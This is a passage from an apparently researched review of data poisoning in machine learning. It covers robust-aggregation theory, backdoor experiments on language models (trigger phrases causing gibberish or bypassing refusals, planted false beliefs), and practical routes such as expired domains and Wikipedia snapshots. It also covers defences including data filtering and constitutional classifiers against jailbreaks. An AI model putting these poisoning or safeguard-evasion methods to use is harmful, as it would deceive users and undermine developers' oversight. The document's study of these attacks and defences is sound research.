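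The most effective attack kept its gradients within the normal spread of honest ones. Against plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, it made training collapse in three of four runs by poisoning only 1% of each batch, using only valid images. The researchers also tried Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several vectors instead of picking one. They set it to tolerate 10% malicious inputs, but 5% drastically reduced accuracy. At that level, Multi-Krum accepted about 91% of the images from this attack and less than 0.1% of those from two cruder ones.

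The attack did much less damage when the researchers updated the parameters with Adam, a method that rescales the averaged gradient before each step. The table gives the network's best accuracy during training with Adam and plain averaging. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Share of poison | With false gradients | With poisoned images | Passes through the data before the best result, with poisoned images |
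|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

False gradients destroyed the model at every level, while poisoned images mostly slowed its training. This matters for language models because developers usually train transformers with Adam or a similar optimizer. Bouaziz and colleagues also attacked small image transformers, with far less success and only at higher levels of poison.

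The simulated attacker also knew the network's current parameters at every step and could add newly designed images each time, whereas someone who posts text on the web usually does so long before training and never sees the parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting a worst case. They show for the first time that poisoned data can ruin a neural network, but their results also show that attacks through data and attacks through gradients are not equally powerful in practice.

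### Why extra parameters can help an attacker

In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) argues more directly that large models are easier to poison. The argument concerns linear and logistic regression with D parameters, trained on H honest examples and P poisoned ones. Without a defence, a single poisoned example can produce any model the attacker wants, whatever D is. The attacker only has to find a data point with the right gradient, and *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this as straightforward for linear and logistic regression.

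Hoang therefore assumes that the developer uses either the geometric median or the clipped mean (the average of the gradients after clipping). Under either rule, a minority of attackers can't make the combined gradient arbitrarily large, but Hoang proves that they may still be able to choose the final model.

In these models, the gradient from an example points along the example's list of features or directly away from it. If those features are random, the gradient is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move. In a model with a million parameters, only about a thousandth of a typical honest gradient's length lies along that direction. The rest points in unrelated directions and mostly cancels out when the developer combines many examples. An attacker can aim a poisoned gradient exactly, so one poisoned example can offset about a thousand honest ones.

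More generally, the useful push from H honest examples is of the order of H/√D, while P poisoned examples can push with a strength of P. The attackers should win when P is larger than H/√D, or equivalently when D is larger than H²/P². Hoang's theorem includes a safety margin. It states that the attackers can choose any target model if

D ≥ 169 × H² / P²

and if three other conditions hold. D must be at least 1,024, H must be at least 6,272 × D × ln D, and the honest features must be equally likely to point in any direction. The result then holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2/D.

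With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with more than millions of parameters are highly insecure if they learn from web data. But for a model at the threshold, the condition on H requires about 150 billion honest examples. Hoang also gives a version for smaller datasets, which requires P to be at least 728 × √(H × ln D). For a linear model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion honest examples, that would be about 15 billion poisoned examples, or 0.1%.

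The factor of 169 is probably much larger than necessary. If the features follow a bell curve and the honest answers contain no noise, the average useful push per example under the geometric median is about 0.8/√D. The threshold for one poisoned example per hundred honest ones would then be roughly 6,400 parameters, so a linear model with fewer than 1.7 million parameters is not necessarily safe.

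The poisoned examples need not look suspicious either. Their features can have the same distribution as honest ones, with answers that agree perfectly with the attacker's target. At that target they produce no gradient, so they count toward staying there, and the honest gradients cancel each other too much to outweigh them. The theorem proves that training would stop at the target if it got there, but not that it would get there from an ordinary starting point.

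### Using fewer dimensions

If extra dimensions help attackers, a developer may be better off using fewer. Hoang first tested this on artificial data with 5,000 honest examples, using two defences that the theorem doesn't cover, the median of each coordinate and the trimmed mean. Adding dimensions at first reduced the error, because the model could represent more of the true pattern. Beyond some point the error rose again, and it eventually exceeded an untrained model's. Two poisoned examples were enough to seriously harm linear regression with the trimmed mean. The best number of dimensions fell as the number of poisoned examples rose.

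The results were similar on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. Hoang trained a linear classifier on random features computed from each image, with the trimmed mean as the defence. Adding features first improved performance and then made it worse, even though no more than 1% of the data was poisoned. At the lowest level tested, each batch of 1,000 contained one poisoned item.

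These experiments used false gradients, not poisoned images. Hoang justifies this by gradient inversion, which is always possible when an attacker can choose any features. But in the image tests, the features are values between 0 and 1 that the software computes from 784 pixels. Many false gradients would not correspond to any image, so the tests probably overstate what an attacker could do with images.

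It is also doubtful that the threshold applies to better defences. *Sever* (2018) describes a method that repeatedly discards examples with suspicious gradients, similar to the filters that Diakonikolas and Kane describe. When the method stops, the average honest gradient is at most on the order of σ√ε plus a small tolerance, where σ is the spread of honest gradients. The σ√ε term has the same form as the error of those filters. The bound doesn't depend on dimension, except possibly through σ.

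The bound can be compared with Hoang's attack when the features follow a bell curve and the answers have no noise. If the attacker's target is a distance r from the true model, the average honest gradient there has length r, and the spread σ in any direction is at most about 1.4r. With 1% poison, σ√ε is therefore at most about 0.14r. Unless the bound's omitted constant is larger than about 7, a filter with enough data should detect that the target is wrong, however many parameters the model has.

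Even an ordinary average would resist this attack, because poisoned examples with no gradient would shrink the average by only 1%. An ordinary average fails against other attacks that use very large gradients, so the filter is necessary. The threshold therefore looks more like a weakness of the two rules than a limit on linear regression. Hoang leaves open whether the result extends to all robust rules.

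Hoang extends the argument to neural networks only informally. In a classifier, the threshold might be of the order of the number of classes times H²/P². A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, with one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, would then become vulnerable at around a billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hoang similarly suggests that models in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters. But he expects the true threshold to be higher, because the gradients of a real network do not point equally in all directions. *Sever*'s guarantee also helps little here, since a small average gradient doesn't ensure that a neural network is good.

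Hoang also conjectures that grouping data by source would help. The developer would compute one gradient from all of a person's examples, which would point closer to the right direction than a gradient from a single example. H and P would then be numbers of people, and the threshold would rise in proportion to the number of examples per person. The developer would have to identify contributors reliably, and attackers could still exploit disagreement between honest people to some extent.

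### The claim that a handful of poisons is enough

In the 2022 version of the EPFL paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues made a much stronger claim about dimension. They wrote that an attacker who wants a wrong answer to one particular question needs on the order of |D|/d poisoned items, where |D| is the size of the dataset and d is the dimension. They took d to be much larger than |D| in the largest models, and concluded that a handful of poisoned items, or perhaps just one, would leave such a model completely vulnerable.

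They gave an intuitive reason based on linear and logistic regression, where each example affects the parameters along only one direction. If there are more dimensions than examples, the honest data leave some directions unconstrained, so an attacker can move the parameters freely along any of them. This is true of such models, but the attack harms only the answers to questions that depend on the chosen direction.

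For the general claim, they cited an anonymous submission with the same title as a paper by Hanneke, Mahmoody, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. That paper proves that if an attacker can replace a share η of the training examples, the smallest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to

VC dimension × η

The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker controls one example in 100,000, the error is about 1%, ignoring constants. The result assumes that some model of the chosen type fits all the honest data perfectly.

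According to a footnote in the 2022 version, d means the VC dimension here, although elsewhere in the paper it is the number of parameters. The two are about the same for linear classifiers but can differ greatly for neural networks. The theorem is also about the worst possible data. When the VC dimension is much larger than the dataset, worst-case theory of this kind can't guarantee accurate learning even if everyone is honest. Large networks often learn well in that situation, so real data are evidently easier than the worst case. The theory therefore can't establish that a handful of poisoned examples would defeat these networks.

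Today's language models also do not necessarily have more parameters than data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. If the formula did apply with d as the number of parameters, it would give about 1,900 poisoned tokens for that model and about 15 for a trillion-parameter model trained on the same text.

In theory, poisoning can do more damage when honest people disagree. Hanneke and colleagues show that when no model fits all the honest data, an attack can at least double the best possible error of any learner that makes no random choices. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that learners that use randomness can limit the additional error to the order of √(VC dimension × η). In the example above, that is about 10% instead of 1%. These results support the EPFL researchers' emphasis on heterogeneity, even if their conclusion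 about a handful of poisons went too far.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues removed the claim from the May 2023 revision, leaving only a general statement in that passage that researchers have connected high dimension with greater security risks. They don't explain the change, but it improves the paper, because their main argument didn't depend on the claim.

Both the dropped formula and more recent theory imply that an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analysed backdoors in linear regression, where the attacker adds a trigger to some examples and gives them a false label. With labels of −1 and +1 and almost no penalty on the parameters, the trigger shifts the model's average output from 0 to

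2a²p / (1 + a²p)

where a is the strength of the trigger and p is the share of poisoned examples. For a = 5, the output is about 0.05 when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, 0.4 at 1% and 1.4 at 10%. While the share is small, the effect is nearly proportional to it, so an attacker facing twice as much clean data needs about twice as many poisoned examples, a prediction that researchers have since tested on language models.

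## What poisoning has done to language models

The largest test of that prediction contradicts it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computation efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text.

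The researchers wanted to implant a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a chosen trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make each token as hard to guess. Text is already visibly broken when perplexity rises by 50. No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but all of them did from 250. The last column gives approximate readings from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

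| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

If 250 poisoned documents were just enough for the smallest model, and the number needed had grown in proportion to the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400. The study tested only three amounts of poison, so it could have missed a slow increase in the number needed. But the training curves show that the two largest models picked up the backdoor after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250, so the number needed may, if anything, fall as models get larger.

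The formula that El-Mhamdi and colleagues dropped in 2023, |D|/d, predicts a constant number of poisoned documents in these runs, because the amount of data grew in step with the number of parameters. Another part of the experiment counts against the formula. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Under the formula, the doubled dataset should need four times as much poison as the halved one, but the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in both.

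A likely reason is that the clean text never contradicts the poison. Granziol and Flynn's formula describes a trigger in a direction along which clean examples also vary, so clean data counteract the poison. When the trigger is an odd phrase that hardly anybody uses, few clean examples can do this. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

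### How far gibberish is from serious harm

A model that produces nonsense after a secret phrase is only a nuisance, because the user can see that something is wrong and few people would type the phrase by accident. A website could include the phrase to stop chatbots from using its pages. Anthropic calls such behaviours low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model in the study.

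Two further experiments came closer to a useful attack. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. The model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers put many of them in the same training step, perhaps because it has to train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps.

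The second experiment concerned the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. This attack is more serious than one that makes a model produce gibberish, because anyone who knows the trigger can bypass the model's refusals. But the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which developers check far more carefully than web text.

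### Poison that survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive the training that follows it. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor. The best evidence on whether backdoors survive comes from an earlier study that used much more poisoned data.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots in two stages, first with examples of good answers and then with pairs of answers in which one was better. They tried four attacks:

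| Aim of the attack | Trigger needed? | Effect after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the user's or developer's private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Models leaned towards the attacker's choice |

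The failure of the third attack is reassuring, because it is the one that safety training is meant to prevent. It also conflicts with a well-known 2024 result by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training did not remove backdoors. They had inserted the backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data, so Zhang and colleagues' experiment was not a direct replication. The trigger still affected Zhang and colleagues' models, which often broke down into incoherent text. The researchers suspect that models with so little training could not learn anything as complicated as a coherent harmful answer, though a more capable model might.

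Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, which clearly persisted when 0.001% of the tokens, or a million, were poisoned. The 250 documents in the later study contained about 420,000 tokens. The two figures are close given how much the set-ups differed, and they make it more plausible that the effect of a small fixed amount of poison can persist in a finished chatbot, at least for this one crude behaviour.

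### False beliefs without a trigger

The fourth attack is the closest to what the EPFL researchers fear, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues wrote conversations about 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The conversations always preferred one printer brand to another, for example, or said that the shorter of two rivers was the longer. The researchers then reworded the questions and checked which answer the model rated more probable. Poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The attack poisoned 0.1% of the training data, and the study does not show whether much less would work.

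A medical experiment used a hundredth of that share. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular open dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. In one case, quoted from the paper in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers used 2,000 articles to replace a million of 100 billion tokens with falsehoods about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%.

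That effect is modest compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time. If the mayor example is a good guide, it is modest because honest text about vaccines is plentiful and contradicts the poison. A small effect could still matter in medicine, where a model may answer millions of questions. The same 2,000 articles might have a much larger effect if they were about a rare disease with little written about it, though that is a guess.

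### Does size protect a model?

The experiments only partly support El-Mhamdi and colleagues' prediction that more impressive models would be easier to manipulate, but they do show that being larger does not reliably protect a model from poisoning.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues report the evidence that most closely matches the prediction. They fine-tuned already trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend when they tried to make models repeat private prompts, but no clear pattern in their other attacks.

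Results are mixed for preference data, the pairs of answers used to teach a chatbot which of two answers is better. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack they altered 3% of the pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned a company or a political subject whenever a trigger was present. On average, this raised the share of answers with the chosen name by 8 percentage points in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, 78 points in the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 points in the one with 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, the increase was smaller in the larger model, at 67 points with 7 billion parameters and 12 with 13 billion. One model with 9 billion parameters hardly changed. Evidently something other than size matters a great deal, perhaps the data each model had seen earlier.

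Fu and colleagues also found that the attack's effect rose log-linearly with the share of poisoned pairs. This is consistent with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues report. When the dataset stays the same size, the share and the number of poisoned items rise together, so such an experiment cannot show which one determines the effect.

The result at 13 billion parameters is worrying because developers normally pretrain larger models on more data. A developer who doubles the training text also doubles the number of places where somebody could put 250 documents. Applying the result to frontier models, with perhaps a hundred times as many parameters, is still an extrapolation.

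### How poison affects overall quality

A backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so it reveals little about how poison affects a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the general effect. They trained five sizes of model, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text with poison mixed in, and compared each with a clean model that had the same design and schedule. The poison was either random text or conversations that switched into French, in larger shares than backdoor studies use. The outcome was perplexity on clean text, where a higher value means worse predictions. Its relative increase roughly followed a power law:

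increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and the researchers fitted C and a to the results.

The squared-distance example suggests that a should be 2, because the mean moves in proportion to ε and the extra loss is the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent is normally 2 whenever the losses are smooth enough around a well-defined best model. Poisoning a thousandth of the data would then do about a millionth of the damage of replacing all of it, ignoring constants. But in their runs a was not a whole number, so one of the assumptions must not hold in training.

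They suggest the cause is a heavy tail of rare but informative examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, but giving them more influence also makes poisoning more effective. The developer who cannot tell speakers of a regional language from fake accounts has the same problem.

The researchers solved a simplified regression problem of this type exactly. They write q for the thinness of the tail. If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed as the poison becomes rarer, the exponent is q/(q + 2), and if honest examples are abundant for every parameter, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2 these are 1/2 and 1. With one poisoned example in 10,000, and again ignoring constants, the three exponents give very different damage:

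| Situation | Exponent | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples per parameter, heavy tail | 1/2 | 1% |
| Abundant examples, heavy tail | 1 | 0.01% |
| Smooth case | 2 | 0.000001% |

When a parameter depends on only a few examples, a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. This is some of the best theoretical support for the EPFL view that many dimensions and heavy-tailed data are a dangerous combination. It is less clear that language models fit this case. Many now train on far more tokens than they have parameters, and Halder and colleagues assume abundant data in their calculation about language models. That calculation also assumes that stopping training after a finite time has the same effect as limiting extreme examples. They found signs of the required heavy tail in the one model they checked, which has 168 million parameters.

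Sensitivity to poison changed during training and varied with model size. The researchers report that the exponent a started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means less damage from small shares of poison, so whether a larger model is more fragile depends on the share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.8, while a large one has C = 4 and a = 1.2. With 10% poison, perplexity rises by 16% in the small model and 25% in the large one. With 1% poison, it rises by 2.5% in the small model and 1.6% in the large one.

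The differences between model sizes may also partly reflect length of training, because the paper lists 39.9 billion training tokens for the largest model, about twice what its formula for the training budget gives. Halder and colleagues warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares of poison, which an attacker could most easily achieve.

### Narrow harm is cheaper than general harm

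Even within one experiment, poisoning took far less altered data with a trigger than without one. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, reversed some of the preferences in a dataset of 42,537 pairs, so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. They then trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With a trigger, reversing 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, was enough to draw out harmful answers if the attackers had a trained copy of the model and used it to choose the most influential pairs. Without a trigger, they had to reverse 25% of the pairs, even when the pairs were selected, to get the same effect as reversing 50% at random.

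This complicates the use of Theorem 2. If 0.00016% of the vectors are malicious, as in the 13-billion-parameter model's data, the theorem's lower bound on the error is only about 0.00016% of the maximum vector length. By that measure the attack is negligible, yet the backdoor works. This is possible because an average that is almost right can still contain a small error where the attacker needs it.

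The experiments therefore support the EPFL group's warning about small amounts of poison better than they support its explanation, which rests on the total error. They also show why a good score on ordinary tests is weak evidence of safety. When the trigger was absent, Zhang and colleagues could not tell the gibberish models from clean ones by the quality of their text, and the medical tests did not detect the planted falsehoods.

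One of the EPFL authors has since worked on a backdoor that would be even harder to find. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and two co-authors optimised poisoned text so that a model learned particular responses to particular prompts. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data, so searching it for the harmful text would find nothing.

### Could an attacker get into the data?

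In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do it. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. If the domain in an address expires, whoever buys it can put anything there. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of one dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

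Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic copies of it. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the timing of past edits that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way. They did not test the estimate by editing Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that its bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Most of the other language editions they examined looked easier to poison than the English one.

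Even a tiny fraction of 6.5% would exceed 250 documents. Anthropic fairly replies that attackers never lacked documents. They mainly struggle to get any page they control into the dataset, and someone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six added checks that the downloaded files match the originals.

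### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known alleged case involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Commentators called the practice "LLM grooming", on the theory that the sites exist mainly to be scraped for training data.

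But many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. A misleading page can then change the answer without changing the model's parameters. This effect ends when the page disappears from the search results, whereas the effect of poisoned training data lasts until the developer retrains the model. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited Pravda articles as sources, as they would if they had just found them through a search.

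Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argued for this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They questioned four chatbots and found that about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references mostly concerned narrow subjects with few reliable pages, so a search turns up little else. NewsGuard had built its questions around claims it knew the network was spreading, and had worded some of the questions to invite a false answer. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The case is weak evidence of poisoned training, although neither study examined training data, so neither can rule out that some of the propaganda also got into the models.

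An older case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, fits the description better. Tay was meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter, but Microsoft withdrew it within a day of its release in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Even in this case, it is unclear how much Tay learned from those users, since it would also repeat phrases on request.

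There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a deployed language model whose pretraining data was deliberately poisoned. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote, and found no malicious changes when they checked two image datasets for signs of their own method. In September 2026, Halder and colleagues' review of earlier work still cited only experiments and feasibility studies. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a good backdoor has no visible effect without its trigger and outsiders cannot inspect the data of most commercial models. But the boldest reading of the EPFL title, that models already in use will cause harm through poisoning, has no clear example yet.

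### The premise that nobody has tested

The EPFL argument depends heavily on disagreement among honest people, but none of these experiments varied it. The backdoor studies could hardly have done so, because honest writers never use the meaningless trigger phrase and so don't disagree about what should follow it. The attacks still succeeded, since the models learned from whatever data they received.

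That is consistent with the theory, in which disagreement helps an attacker only once the developer tries to filter or limit unusual contributions. To test this premise, researchers would need to train a language model with such a defence on text grouped by author, with equal amounts of poison on subjects where the honest authors agree and subjects where they disagree. If the EPFL argument is right, the defence should work much better on the subjects where the honest authors agree.

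## Repairs, layered defences and the call for a moratorium

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it, train it further on examples of good behaviour, write instructions for it and put filters around it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call such measures "alchemical fixes", after a talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists had some methods that worked, but they also believed leeches could cure diseases. The sixth premise of the EPFL argument is that none of these fixes comes with a guarantee.

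### Testing, patches and written instructions

Tests cover only a few of the prompts that people might use. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that 15% of each day's Google searches have never been made before. They also cite a study in which YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first phrase would have missed the unscientific videos.

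Random testing can still provide evidence that failures are rare in ordinary use. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from real traffic and the model handles all of them well, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one such prompt in 1,000 causes a failure. But an attacker chooses the prompt, and random tests would almost certainly miss a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, because there are 10²⁰ possible phrases.

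Patches tend to fix only the cases people have noticed. After press coverage in 2018, a translation system stopped assigning genders to gender-neutral Turkish pronouns, but the same problem turned up in 2021 with Hungarian. TikTok removed videos with the hashtag #StoptheSteal but overlooked #StoptheStealing.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that further training on reliable data reduces harm, but object that a model may behave well in most settings and still spread disinformation when someone prompts it in an unexpected way. They are more critical of written instructions placed before the user's message, which users of early chatbots could get around very easily. They add that a long conversation can push the instructions out of the text the model takes in. Software can avoid this by resending the instructions and dropping older messages.

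The last fix, teaching a model which messages are sensitive, would require the secure database of human judgments that they found lacking.

Later research supports the complaint about further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that anyone who can retrain a model can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred training steps or fewer. But a repair without a guarantee may still prevent most of the harm, and some defences have improved a great deal since 2023.

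### Removing dangerous text before training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning material that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter first searched each training document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents passed this check. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded the rest. In the milder version, for the final phase of training, they used a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

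The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one kind of question about the dangerous subject. To simulate an attacker, the researchers retrained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

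This is some evidence against the claim that restricting training data must greatly harm performance, because discarding about one document in twelve did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. However, the filter removed only one subject, and the models were weaker than other open models of their size. Keeping only verified text would remove far more.

In this experiment, the attacker downloads a finished model and changes its parameters, and the developer is honest and knows in advance which subject to exclude. Someone who poisons web text, by contrast, can write about anything, and a list of biological terms would not catch a false name for a village mayor. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from many sources.

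One of their failed experiments is relevant to poisoning. They rewrote the dangerous documents to contain false biology and mixed them into the training data, hoping to reduce the model's dangerous knowledge further. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the method failed because they had falsified each document separately, so the falsehoods did not add up to a coherent false account. A propagandist trying to instil a complicated false view in a model might have the same difficulty.

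Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies in the prompt. A second method, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

### Screening prompts and answers

A developer who keeps a model's parameters private can also put filters around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers as it produced them. A language model wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the system should allow. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to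 4.4%. They also increased the computation required by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a classifier works better when it reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, their final system first uses a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the model computes while it writes. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more expensive check. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model and refuses about one harmless request in 2,000.

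The company invited people to attack each version by trying to make it answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. In the table, an attack is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Rate per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
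| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Final system, with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, so luck may account for part of the improvement. Researchers have since bypassed several similar filters, including earlier versions of Anthropic's.

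Even a successful attack can leave the attacker with a less capable model. In a test of two jailbreaks, the model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A theorem about worst-case error does not account for this loss, which may matter a good deal in practice.

The written rules partly address the complaint that nobody has a trustworthy database of human judgments. A company can write down what it forbids on chemical weapons without surveying people. Such rules are much harder to write for political or religious subjects, where people disagree about what a model should say.

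These filters are designed for attacks by users, and they rely on the developer knowing what a harmful answer looks like. They could probably stop a backdoor that produces gibberish. A planted falsehood is harder to stop, because the filter would have to distinguish it from the truth. The classifiers are language models too, and presumably learned from much the same web text, so they could have learned the same falsehood as the main model.

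### Checking and cleaning the data

Provenance checks deal with poisoning more directly. Six dataset maintainers added such checks after Carlini and colleagues' warning. The checks stop content from being swapped later, but they don't filter out poisoned content that was already on the page when the maintainer first recorded it. They also don't show whether an author is honest, which is why El-Mhamdi and colleagues want to certify the people who supply data too.

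Developers could also search the training data for poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' largest training run, the 250 poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. If the clean documents were of similar length, the run used about 155 million of them. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of these would discard about 155,000 clean documents while looking for the 250 poisoned ones.

Losing that much text at random would hardly affect the model. But a detector that looks for unusual text will make its mistakes mostly on unusual writers, such as speakers of a regional language. It could also miss well-hidden poison like that in *Winter Soldier*.

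### How strong are realistic attacks on phones?

Research on federated learning poses the most direct challenge to the EPFL group's view of poisoning. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) object that earlier studies often let the attacker control a quarter of the participants, which would be 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations.

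They argue that an attacker could realistically feed false data to at most 0.1% of phones. Sending false gradients requires breaking into the phone's software, so they put that limit at 0.01%. The table gives the accuracy of models trained by plain averaging, with no defence, under attacks at these limits.

| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% | False gradients from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
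| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

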